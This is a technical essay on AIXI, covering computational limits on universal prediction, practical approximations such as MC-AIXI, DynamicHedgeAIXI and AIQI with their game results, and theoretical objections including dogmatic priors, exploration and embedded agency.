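Running a program produces data, and prediction requires working backwards from the data to programs that could have produced them. A computer could do this quickly if every function that is easy to compute were also easy to reverse. If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, they can be used to expand a short secret key into a long sequence that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. A short program generates the sequence, so a universal predictor should learn to predict it, but no fast predictor can, because its success would distinguish the sequence from coin flips. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) adds that one-way functions rule out an efficient universal learner even if it is allowed a fixed amount of error.

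AIXI itself could break codes. Hutter considers a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used system that relies on the difficulty of finding a large number's prime factors. The program that decrypts the message by trying every possible factor is short, so AIXI would need very little data to learn it. The program is extremely slow, but AIXI's definition ignores running time.

If secure encryption is possible, no fast program can predict everything that AIXI's predictor can, even when the data come from a fast program. This is strong evidence against a fast approximation that keeps all of AIXI's generality, but weak evidence against strong AI, because people can't break good codes either. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) makes a similar distinction between very broad learning tasks, which are intractable if standard cryptographic assumptions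 hold, and narrower ones that are more likely to have efficient solutions.

Hirahara and Nanashima also constructed a predictor that depends on no unproven assumption. It generates random programs, gives each one the older data as input, and keeps those that reproduce a short block of recent data. A block of 10 bits takes about 1,000 tries. The predictor doesn't require programs to reproduce everything seen so far, because almost no random program would match a long history. They proved that if any efficient program can predict the next bit of a source to a given accuracy, a version of their predictor can too.

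This is close to what the formal approach needs, since it is guaranteed to match the best efficient predictor, though not to predict everything. But it covers only prediction, not the choice of actions, and Hirahara and Nanashima say that a large hidden constant may make it too slow to use.

### What changed in October 2026

Another reason to expect exponential running times was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which each of n variables must be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. One condition might be "A is true or B is false or C is true". Trying all the combinations takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

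OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 with algorithms that their AI models had found. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI's algorithm even counts the solutions exactly. According to Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Anthropic's takes a time of about

2 to the power of (a constant × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

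The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than n. This could help with the search for programs, because a computer can rewrite that search as a 3-SAT puzzle. But the puzzle needs extra variables, because it has to describe the program's whole run as well as its l bits. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) explains that the standard method turns a run of t steps into a circuit with up to on the order of t × log t parts, and the puzzle needs roughly one variable for each part.

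Trying every 8,000-bit program for a million steps each would take about 2^8020 steps. Even if the puzzle needed only one variable per step, it would have a million variables, and the new algorithm would take more than 2^500,000 steps, ignoring the constant. That is far slower than blind search. The algorithm could help only if the running time t were barely larger than the program length l. But a program that compresses data has to print more bits than it contains, so it takes more than l steps, and an intelligent program would take vastly more.

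This calculation assumes the standard encoding, and someone might find a more compact one. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports the same obstacle in problems about networks, where a natural encoding needs on the order of n log n variables, which cancels the improvement.

The new algorithms are also useless for puzzles of any realistic size. Majdoddin calculated how large a puzzle must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older methods. For puzzles with as many conditions as variables, and after several improvements to the algorithm, the answer was about 2^420 conditions, which is more than 10^126. By Lloyd's estimate, the universe has room for 10^90 bits. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated puzzle size was 2 to the power of 8.6 billion.

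The refutation leaves both P versus NP and the existence of one-way functions open. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams asked OpenAI early on whether its result affected encryption, and that the company had checked and was reasonably sure it didn't. The refutation does show that a widely held belief about the minimum computation a problem requires can be wrong, which is a reason for caution about other such beliefs.

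### How this compares with other routes

It is uncertain how much computing power the other routes would need, but all of them would need far less than AIXItl. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second is enough to do what the human brain does, given the right software. At that speed, 30 years of thinking takes about 10^24 operations.

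Copying a particular brain would probably take more computing power. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that whole brain emulation would need about 10^18 operations per second if simple model neurons are detailed enough, and about 10^22 if the simulation has to include the electrical behaviour of each part of a cell.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, that their nervous systems performed about 10^4 operations per second on average, and that evolution lasted about 10^16 seconds. The product is 10^41 operations. This total covers only the animals' nervous systems, so simulating their surroundings would take more computation.

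The research group Epoch AI estimated that the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the most of any known run at the time. The table shows the longest program that AIXItl could handle for a single action with each amount of computation, assuming that each program takes one operation and set-up takes none.

| Computation | Total operations | Longest programs for AIXItl |
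| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain-level software for 30 years (2020 estimate) | 10^24 | 79 bits |
| Grok 4's training run (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 88 bits |
| Emulation with simple neurons for 30 years (2008 estimate) | 10^27 | 89 bits |
| Emulation with detailed cells for 30 years (2008 estimate) | 10^31 | 102 bits |
| Rerun of evolution (2020 estimate) | 10^41 | 136 bits |
| The universe so far (Lloyd) | 10^120 | 398 bits |

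A training run a thousand times larger than Grok 4's, which leaves plenty of room for growth in 2026, would add only ten bits.

The evolution estimate is the most informative for the formal approach, because evolution started without a design for a mind and found one. If Cotra's figure is roughly right, the search took about 10^41 operations, which would be enough for AIXItl to search only programs of up to 17 bytes. Evolution needed far less computation than AIXItl would because it built on partial successes. An animal that was slightly better at finding food left more offspring, and their descendants improved on it. AIXItl gains nothing from a program that is nearly good enough. Training a neural network also proceeds by small improvements, so it too needs far less computation than AIXItl's search.

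Evolution may have been lucky, though. Intelligent beings will always find that intelligence arose on their planet, even if it arises on only one in a billion and a typical rerun of evolution would fail to produce it. Hutter also worries that evolution may have used its enormous computing power to store information in our genes that no short algorithm could work out in a reasonable time. Engineers could then copy that information from genes or brains, but they could not derive an efficient intelligent program from a simple definition like AIXI.

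## What programs built directly from AIXI have achieved

MC-AIXI was Veness and colleagues' attempt at direct construction (strength 1). "MC" stands for Monte Carlo, which means estimating by random sampling. By December 2010, the date of the fullest account, the program had learned to play eight small games almost perfectly and Pac-Man passably, all on one workstation. Its successors have taken on somewhat richer problems, but none has come close to the range of tasks that strong AI requires.

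### Replacing AIXI's two parts

AIXI predicts with every computable environment. MC-AIXI predicts with context trees, which are rules for guessing the next bit from the last few bits. A very simple tree ignores the past and uses one probability throughout. A deeper one uses one probability when the last bit was a 0 and another when it was a 1, and still deeper trees look further back. Each tree learns its probabilities by counting. If a context has so far led to a zeros and b ones, the probability that a 1 comes next is

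(b + 1/2) ÷ (a + b + 1)

Suppose the data are 0101010. With a maximum depth of one, there are two trees, each with a starting weight of one half. The first tree ignores the previous bit. There are three 1s and three 0s after the first bit, so this tree gives a 50% chance that the next bit is 1. The second tree uses the previous bit. A 1 has followed a 0 three times out of three, so this tree gives a chance of 3.5/4, or 87.5%. It also predicted the earlier bits much better, so Bayes' rule now gives it 20 times the weight of the first. The weighted average of the two predictions is about 86%.

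The number of trees grows extremely fast with their maximum depth. There are 458,330 trees at a maximum depth of five, and the program used depths of 32 to 96. A 1995 algorithm called context tree weighting makes it feasible to average over all of them. It computes the exact average by updating only the nodes on one path for each new bit, which is six nodes at depth five. Veness and colleagues adapted it so that the trees could use the agent's actions as context without predicting them.

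The other replacement is for planning. In Pac-Man, the agent has 4 actions and up to 2^16 possible observations per move, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 5 × 10^21 futures, even without counting different rewards. MC-AIXI instead samples a few hundred or a few thousand futures. For each one it does the following:

1. It moves down a tree of futures it has already sampled, choosing promising or neglected actions and drawing each percept at random from the context trees' predictions.
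2. When it reaches a situation that is not in the tree, it adds it.
3. It plays random actions from there to the end of its planning horizon and adds up the reward.
4. It uses the total to update the average reward of every action along the path.

In step 1, the program picks the action with the highest score. An action's score is its average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, plus C × √(log of all visits ÷ visits to this action). If C is 1, and the program has tried left 90 times with an average reward of 0.6 and right 10 times with an average of 0.5, the scores are about 0.83 for left and 1.18 for right, so it tries right next. With unlimited samples, the estimates would approach the result of a full search.

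The two formulas below are nearly the same. The first is AIXI's, written in an equivalent form that sums over probabilistic environments ρ instead of programs. The second is the one MC-AIXI approximates by sampling. Each x is a percept, and m is how far ahead the agent plans.

AIXI: aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(xₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(ρ) 2^(−K(ρ)) ρ(x₁…xₜ₊ₘ | a₁…aₜ₊ₘ)

MC-AIXI: aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(xₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(M) 2^(−Γ(M)) Pr(x₁…xₜ₊ₘ | M, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ)

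Only the last sum differs. M is a set of context trees, one for each bit of the percept, and Γ(M) is the number of bits needed to describe their shapes, so simpler trees still get more weight. But MC-AIXI's sum leaves out every environment that can't be predicted from a bounded stretch of recent history. If a sign shows a door code at the start and the agent needs it 200 moves later, AIXI can learn to use the code, but MC-AIXI no longer has access to it.

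MC-AIXI also lost most of AIXI's automatic exploration. It planned only 2 to 12 moves ahead, too few to capture most of the benefits of exploring, so Veness and colleagues made it act at random some of the time. In Pac-Man, almost all its moves were random at first, and about 37% still were after 100,000 cycles.

### Nine games

The program started without the rules of any game. It received strings of bits and had to learn what they meant while it played. The table shows what it needed for near-optimal play.

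| Game | Task | Cycles of experience | Sampled futures per action | Seconds per action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1d maze | Find one of four cells without seeing anything | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | Find cheese, seeing only adjacent walls | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | Listen, then open the door without a tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | Same, but listen sitting down and stand up first | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
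| 4×4 grid | Find a corner without seeing anything | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Noughts and crosses | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats a winning rock | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | Play poker with a three-card deck | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Pac-Man | Eat food and avoid ghosts with limited sight | Not reached | – | – |

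In Tiger, listening loses the agent 1 point and is right 85% of the time. Opening the correct door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After listening once, the agent should expect to lose 6.5 points by opening the door that sounds safe. If it listens twice and hears the same answer, it is 97% sure and can expect to gain about 6.7 points by opening that door. To do well, the agent therefore has to give up points to listen, and remember and combine what it hears, which MC-AIXI learned to do.

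Veness and colleagues compared their program, MC-AIXI, with two earlier general learners. U-Tree splits its history into different situations whenever a split seems to help predict reward, and Active-LZ bases its predictions on a data compression method. The researchers let each program learn with some random exploration, then switched the exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. MC-AIXI matched or beat both in all eight of the smaller games. Active-LZ kept improving but learned much more slowly, and it could not play noughts and crosses in reasonable time because it had to list all 19,683 possible boards in each cycle. U-Tree did well in most games, but testing for splits was so slow that its runs stopped at 50,000 cycles.

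This was a good result for a general program, since the same algorithm learned to play poker and find cheese, although its designers adjusted settings such as tree depth and planning horizon for each game. But it needed a lot of practice for such simple games, with five million cycles for a version of poker with three cards and half a million for noughts and crosses.

Pac-Man was the most ambitious test. The maze was 17 cells square, and the game had about 10^60 possible states. The agent could see only nearby walls and any ghosts or food in a straight line from it, and it could smell food up to four cells away. It learned not to run into walls, to look for food and to flee from ghosts. It did not learn to hunt ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

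The settings explain the erratic behaviour. Each cycle takes 26 bits to record (2 for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward), and the trees used only about the last 96 bits, so the program based its predictions on fewer than four cycles. In a long corridor with nothing in sight, it probably could not tell where it had come from, and it could not remember a map of the maze.

### Giving the agent better questions

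A serious weakness of context trees is that they must use recent bits in order. If the next bit depends only on the one 20 places back, and the 19 bits in between are random, a tree cannot skip those 19. It has to learn separately what follows each of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations of the last 20 bits.

Several papers between 2012 and 2014 enlarged the set of models. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) later replaced the recent bits with yes-or-no questions about the history, written in a formal logic. These questions can refer to any part of the history, so "was the lamp red 20 steps ago?" would solve the problem above.

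Their main test was a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections. At each step, the agent saw a positive, negative or missing test result for each person. It could do nothing, quarantine a share of the best-connected people or vaccinate a fifth of the network. It lost reward for positive tests and for the measures it took, and earned a bonus for ending the epidemic. The researchers generated 1,489 questions, such as whether the observed infection rate was above a certain level, and a selection algorithm narrowed these down.

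With a weak vaccine, the agent learned to quarantine people at almost every step, which quickly ended the outbreak and may have been optimal. With a strong vaccine, it vaccinated almost constantly, even though only the first two doses helped each person. None of its questions let it track how many doses people had received, so it could not learn that a third was useless. Yang-Zhao and colleagues concede that, apart from the weak-vaccine case, its behaviour was not optimal. They also wrote that, twenty years after AIXI's introduction, it was still an open problem whether anyone could build a good practical approximation.

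A fixed list of questions causes errors that no amount of experience can remove. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, therefore let a person supply new models while the agent was running. Their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, weights its models by how well they have predicted rewards. A new model has no record, so it starts with the weight it would have if it had predicted as well as the whole mixture so far. Its weight can then rise or fall quickly. The agent's total error in estimating future reward is at most proportional to the number of times the best model changes, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of models the agent has ever had.

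In the experiments, a program stood in for the human expert. Every 4,000 steps, it replaced the model with the lowest weight. At first, 5% of a new model's questions came from a list of useful ones, and this share rose by 5 percentage points with each replacement. In the epidemic and in a small taxi game, the agent easily beat U-Tree and a similar method, but it did not improve until its models began to include useful questions. In rock-paper-scissors, where only two questions matter, U-Tree found them quickly and was more stable than the agent.

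Yang-Zhao and colleagues called this agent the richest direct approximation of AIXI at the time, but admitted that it moves "a huge burden of learning" to the human expert. The formula specified how to combine the models, but much of the useful knowledge came from whoever wrote the questions. In 2025, *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* still cited the original MC-AIXI as its example of a practical approximation.

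### An agent that predicts its own reward

AIQI, the universal agent that Kim and Lee introduced in February 2026, predicts each action's return instead of planning. The return is the discounted reward over the next H cycles, rounded down to one of M levels.

The agent learns an action's return only H cycles later. Kim and Lee solve this problem by using several predictors in rotation. With a horizon of 12 cycles and 12 predictors, the first predictor handles cycles 1, 13, 25 and so on. By cycle 13, the agent has received all twelve rewards that make up the return from cycle 1, so the predictor can learn from that return before making its next forecast.

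The main theorem about AIQI guarantees that, with suitable settings, its expected reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible. For a margin of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a discount of 10% per cycle, the proof needs 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 cycles, 104 predictors and random actions at most once in 1,000 cycles. The theorem doesn't limit how long AIQI may take to reach that margin.

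The theorem is consistent with Hutter's example of the doors to heaven and hell, in which no agent can be sure of doing well, because it compares the agent's performance only with the best possible from its current situation. Once AIQI has walked into hell, every policy earns zero, so it is doing as well as possible. Even so, AIXI has no guarantee this strong. An earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter shows that no policy without randomness can meet this guarantee for margins below one quarter.

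The theorem assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the truth about its own returns. This assumption, called a grain of truth, is hard to satisfy because the returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its predictors, so the hypotheses have to describe the agent that contains them. Kim and Lee show that it can be satisfied with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Their proof technique also removes a doubtful assumption from the theory of Self-AIXI, a related agent that models its own behaviour.

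Unlike AIXI, AIQI can misjudge a move's value when it learns from watching another player. Suppose a safe first move always gives a reward of 0.2, while a risky one gives 1 if every later move is right and 0 otherwise. If AIQI watches a player who gets the later moves right only 10% of the time, it learns to expect a reward of 0.1 from the risky move and chooses the safe one. AIXI would learn the rules of the game from the same evidence and get the reward of 1.

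Kim and Lee tested a version of AIQI that predicts with context trees on three of the games from 2010: biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid. They ran AIQI and MC-AIXI eight times each and plotted reward against wall-clock time. AIQI did better in all three games because it takes far less time to choose each action. But MC-AIXI sampled only 200 futures per action in rock-paper-scissors and 40 in the grid, compared with the 5,000 and 500 it had used for near-optimal play. Kim and Lee say that MC-AIXI can still play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

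The theorem also guarantees nothing about the program Kim and Lee tested, because it requires more predictors than there are cycles in the horizon and the program used equal numbers. With that setting, the proof works only for margins of 5 or more, which is meaningless on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim and Lee regard the extra predictors as purely a device for the proof. They may be right, but then the evidence for the practical version comes only from three small games.

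### Why the programs stayed small

The best-supported explanation is that their models were too limited. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect MC-AIXI to handle real images or sound. The clearest evidence comes from the epidemic task, where the same agent earned less reward and showed no clear pattern of behaviour when Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng chose the questions with a standard statistical method instead of their own. Only the questions had changed, so they must have caused the worse results.

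Planning mattered less in the early games. Veness and colleagues replaced their search with a cruder one that only compares the agent's next actions and assumes random play afterwards. Average reward stayed the same or nearly the same in six of the eight smaller games. It fell from 0.25 to 0.20 in rock-paper-scissors and from 3.97 to −0.97 in Extended Tiger, where an agent that listened forever would do about as badly, earning −1 per cycle. Veness and colleagues suspect that their games were too easy to need much planning. Long planning horizons were still a problem in 2023, when the taxi game used a 2×5 grid instead of the usual 5×5, partly to shorten the plans. AIQI removes the computation needed for planning but still uses context trees, and it hasn't yet gone beyond small games either.

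Lack of investment is harder to rule out. MC-AIXI ran on eight processor cores in 2010, and the epidemic agent ran on twelve in 2022. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used for the largest AI training runs grew about fourfold a year for a decade, or about a millionfold in total. Nobody has published a test of MC-AIXI at anything like the scale of those runs. Veness and colleagues were optimistic that more computing power would help, because Pac-Man scores rose with more experience and more search, and a trial version of the search ran well on four to eight cores.

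More money would probably not have been enough. Each extra bit of context can double the number of combinations that the trees have to learn separately. In the worst case, a million times more experience would let them use only about 20 more bits of context, which is less than the 26 bits needed to record a single move in Pac-Man.

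## Objections to AIXI's assumptions, and the replies

Faster computers would not solve every problem with AIXI. Its definition leaves the choice of universal machine open, it can stop exploring too early, no simple program can match the generality of its predictor, and it treats its own computations as happening outside the world. Hutter or Legg, who both helped build the theory, wrote or co-wrote most of the theorems behind these objections.

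### The choice of universal machine

In principle, the choice of universal machine matters little for prediction, because changing machines increases the complexity of anything by at most the length of an interpreter (the translator mentioned earlier).

Suppose a process has a complexity of 1,000 bits on machine A, and machine B needs a 200-bit interpreter to run A's programs. The complexity on B is then at most 1,200 bits, and Solomonoff's limit on the total squared error rises from about 347 to about 416. If the interpreter takes a million bits, the limit rises to about 347,000. The predictor still learns the process eventually, but it could first make more than a million predictions that are off by 0.5.

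An agent doesn't have even this protection. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how to build a universal prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy, however bad:

1. Choose a policy that a program can carry out, such as "always pull the left lever".
2. Describe an environment that behaves as the ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows this policy, but pays nothing for ever after the first deviation.
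3. Build a new prior that gives this punishing environment 100 times as much weight as the whole of the ordinary prior.

While the agent obeys, its observations can't change the 100-to-1 ratio, because the punishing environment and the ordinary prior make the same predictions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIXI expects an average reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, from disobeying. It therefore keeps pulling the left lever as long as it expects more than 0.01 per pull, even if the right lever would give a reward of 1 every time.

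Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent must predict bits, and the policy gets only every third one right. AIXI follows the policy and earns 1/3 per bit, although flipping a coin would earn 1/2.

One could allow only machines with short interpreters between them, but this would not exclude the dogmatic prior. In the example above, the bad machine can run the good machine's programs with a 7-bit interpreter. The interpreter in the other direction mainly has to describe the good machine and the policy, so it is also short if they are simple. The rule would exclude another of Leike and Hutter's bad priors, which makes all policies look equally good over a lifetime of m cycles, because one of its interpreters takes m bits. Leike and Hutter add that any such rule needs a reference machine to measure from, so someone still has to choose a machine. In 2010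 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer.

These results weaken two of the claims made for AIXI. AIXI is sure of the top score on the Legg-Hutter measure only if the measure and the agent use the same machine. For any chosen margin, the measure can be defined with a machine on which a policy of doing nothing scores within that margin of the maximum. Pareto optimality is worthless as a recommendation because every policy has it. Suppose a rival policy seems to do at least as well as yours in every environment and better in some. At some point the two choose different actions, and some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after your choice and 0 forever after the rival's, so the rival does worse there.

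The main reply is that nobody would choose the dogmatic machine by accident, and Leike and Hutter call it unnatural. They still think AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI, but a relative one. A milder version of the problem is realistic, however, because any agent that plans by Bayes' rule can start out so pessimistic about untried actions that it never tests them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a version of the theorem in which each environment has a twin that behaves identically until the agent deviates and then punishes it. A practical program with a short list of hypotheses could have the same trouble if the list included such twins. Its designers can inspect the prior, and they can also make the program explore regardless of its prior.

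### Exploration

In some computable environments, AIXI never becomes optimal because it explores too little. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI, like every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, eventually stops exploring.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* whether any agent could do better. They call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks to zero in every environment. The weak version requires only that the average shortfall shrinks to zero, so the agent may keep exploring if it does so less and less often.

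No deterministic policy meets the strong standard. The proof is easiest to follow with particular numbers, so take a discount of 5% per cycle and a scale on which a reward of 1 in every cycle is worth 1:

1. In one world, "up" always pays 0.5 and "down" always pays 0. The best policy is to choose up every time, which is worth 0.5.
2. A strongly optimal policy must at some point stop choosing down six times in a row. At the start of any such run, its value is at most 0.5 × 0.95⁶, or about 0.37, which is too far below 0.5.
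3. A different world is identical up to that point. After it, the sixth down in a row pays 1, and so does every later down. Always choosing down is then worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.
4. The policy never makes the run of six, so it never sees any difference between the two worlds. In the second one it falls short by at least 0.27 for ever.

This argument doesn't always apply to an agent that acts at random. If the agent never stops trying long runs of "down" but tries them less and less often, it can find the hidden reward while losing less and less to exploration.

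Some policies meet the weak standard under ordinary discounting, but none of them is computable. The argument that proved AIXI uncomputable also applies here, because an environment can run any computable deterministic policy and reward the agent only for deviating from it. A machine that matched people at every task would also fail this standard, so failing it is little evidence about whether strong AI is possible.

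Several later agents add exploration to AIXI's method. BayesExp, which Lattimore described in 2013, meets the weak standard. Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that a Thompson sampling agent's expected shortfall goes to zero, and that its total loss grows more slowly than time if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Inq, introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), meets the strong standard if it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Inq is uncomputable, and no computable policy, even a randomized one, can match it across all computable environments.

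Leike and Hutter point out, however, that exploration requires BayesExp to take actions that, by its own estimate, are probably very harmful or dangerous. All these standards, like AIQI's guarantee, count an agent as optimal once it has fallen into a trap that no policy can escape. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* treats this as a seemingly unavoidable consequence of learning where mistakes can be permanent.

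This problem affects any machine that learns by acting, not just those based on AIXI. People avoid much of it by learning from others. For example, nobody has to eat every kind of mushroom to find out which ones are poisonous. A machine could use human records in the same way, which is one reason a program built from AIXI's formula might still need human data.

### Why a general predictor cannot be simple

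Solomonoff's predictor has a one-line definition, so it is natural to hope for a computable predictor that is almost as general and almost as short. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that none exists. He counts a program as having learned a sequence if it makes only a finite number of mistakes. A program that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must then have a complexity of about n bits or more itself. The proof builds on the contrary sequence mentioned earlier, which always does the opposite of what a given program predicts:

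1. Take a predictor that learns every sequence of up to n bits of complexity.
2. Write a program that runs this predictor on the sequence so far and prints the opposite bit. It needs only a few instructions beyond the predictor's own code, so the sequence it prints is hardly more complex than the predictor.
3. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong. The sequence is therefore not one of those it can learn, and must have a complexity of more than n bits.
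4. The predictor's own complexity must then be greater than n bits minus those few instructions.

Unlimited time and data don't help the predictor. Neither does random guessing, because the opposing program can print whichever bit the predictor assigns a lower probability.

Predictors of roughly this minimum size exist. For n = 1,000, Legg's example runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits in parallel and follows one that matches the data. Some of these programs will never print another bit, so the predictor stores the number of programs that print forever and uses it to determine when to stop waiting for the others. Including this number, the predictor takes about 1,021 bits plus a constant.

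A learning program cannot escape the theorem by starting small and growing more complex as it learns. Everything it works out from the sequence follows from its original code and the bits it has seen, and the theorem already allows for this. Legg concludes that nobody can learn the missing information from the sequence itself.

The complexity could come from outside data. A network trained on a trillion bits of text can be a far more complex program than the code that trained it, so under the theorem it could also be far more general. But text is unlikely to contain the number of 1,000-bit programs that print for ever.

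A better reply is that these hard sequences probably never occur. Legg proved that one small, fixed predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate fast enough to reach the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. Any program that generates a sequence this predictor cannot learn must break that limit for infinitely many bits. Beyond the 400th bit, 2^n is more than Lloyd's estimate of all the operations the universe has performed, so no physical process could keep producing such a sequence.

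This small predictor is useless in practice because it also works by trying every program. After 20 bits of data, it needs about 4 trillion steps to make its next prediction, and after 200 bits it needs more than Lloyd's total. So for sequences that could occur in the real world, the obstacle is again computing time, not the predictor's complexity.

The theorem still holds when the measure of complexity includes computing time, because reversing a bit takes almost no time. Every fast predictor therefore has an opponent that is almost as fast. In practice, this matters only if something in the world runs a copy of the predictor to defeat it.

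The theorem matters more in practice as a limit on theory. Legg expected research on very general predictors to become mainly experimental at some point, because the theory behind such complex programs would be too difficult to work with. He also estimated that the limit on proofs mentioned earlier begins at a complexity of around 1,000 bits. If someone could prove that a program learns every sequence up to a higher complexity than that, a short program could search for the proof and print the predictor it describes, so the predictor would not be complex after all. Legg applied the same conclusions to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring reward. These limits are a reason to doubt that anyone will derive strong AI from AIXI by mathematics alone, but engineers can use a program without a proof of what it can learn.

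### An agent outside its own world

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and does not think the game is running the player's brain. AIXI similarly assumes that nothing in its environment can change how it chooses its actions. But a real machine's computations happen inside a physical object that can overheat or lose power.

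AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, and no program can do exactly what AIXI does. Its hypotheses therefore include neither AIXI itself nor an environment that contains another AIXI.

AIXI can still learn some things about its own hardware. If a teacher withholds reward each time the robot reaches for its power switch, AIXI can learn to leave the switch alone, just as it learns any other regularity. But it cannot learn from an accident that destroys it, and it has no hypothesis in which damage to its processor makes its future choices worse.

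Enlarging the list of hypotheses is hard because one addition can make another necessary. Suppose two players each list the strategies the other might use and work out their best replies. The first player's best reply may be missing from the second player's list. If the second player adds it, the second player's best reply may change to one that is missing from the first player's list. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. A solution needs a set of strategies that includes the best replies to the strategies in it.

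#### Reflective oracles

The reflective oracle, the hypothetical device mentioned earlier with AIQI, provides such a set. A program can use it to check whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above a given number. Ordinarily this leads to a contradiction, because a program could check whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the true probability equals the given number. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and both answers are allowed.

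A version of AIXI can then use hypotheses that consult the oracle. The agent can itself run as a program that consults the oracle, so its hypotheses include other agents like it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approach their answers if it runs for long enough. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses the same method to construct an agent that predicts its own behaviour and has consistent beliefs about its own policy.

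Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but say its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. It is therefore unclear how the agent would reason about improving its own code.

#### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth and Hutter tested the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world. Their "joint AIXI" applies the universal prior to the whole record of actions and percepts, so the programs it considers must account for its own actions as well as its percepts.

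They found that this can fail in an extremely simple environment, where the reward is always a copy of the last action. For at least one sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain of this rule, and the total probability it gives to the true rewards falls to zero. This happens partly because the universal prior's probabilities for the next bit add up to less than one. When Wyeth and Hutter rescaled them to add up to one, the predictor learned every deterministic computable environment.

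The failure is less damaging than it sounds, because the proof has an adversary choose a sequence of actions that no program can generate. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions itself. Whether the rescaled version can also learn environments that involve chance is an open problem.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) develops the same idea further. Each hypothesis is a whole universe, a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its perceptions. A new kind of oracle answers questions about the agent's own predictions, so the agent's hypotheses can include the agent itself. The predictions of such agents then become accurate even when they are predicting one another.

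Such agents can also behave differently from AIXI. In the prisoner's dilemma, say two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting always earns more if the other player's choice is fixed. But suppose the agent faces a copy of itself and expects the copy to make the same choice with 90% probability. Cooperating then earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, and defecting earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. An agent that counts its own choice as evidence about the copy therefore cooperates.

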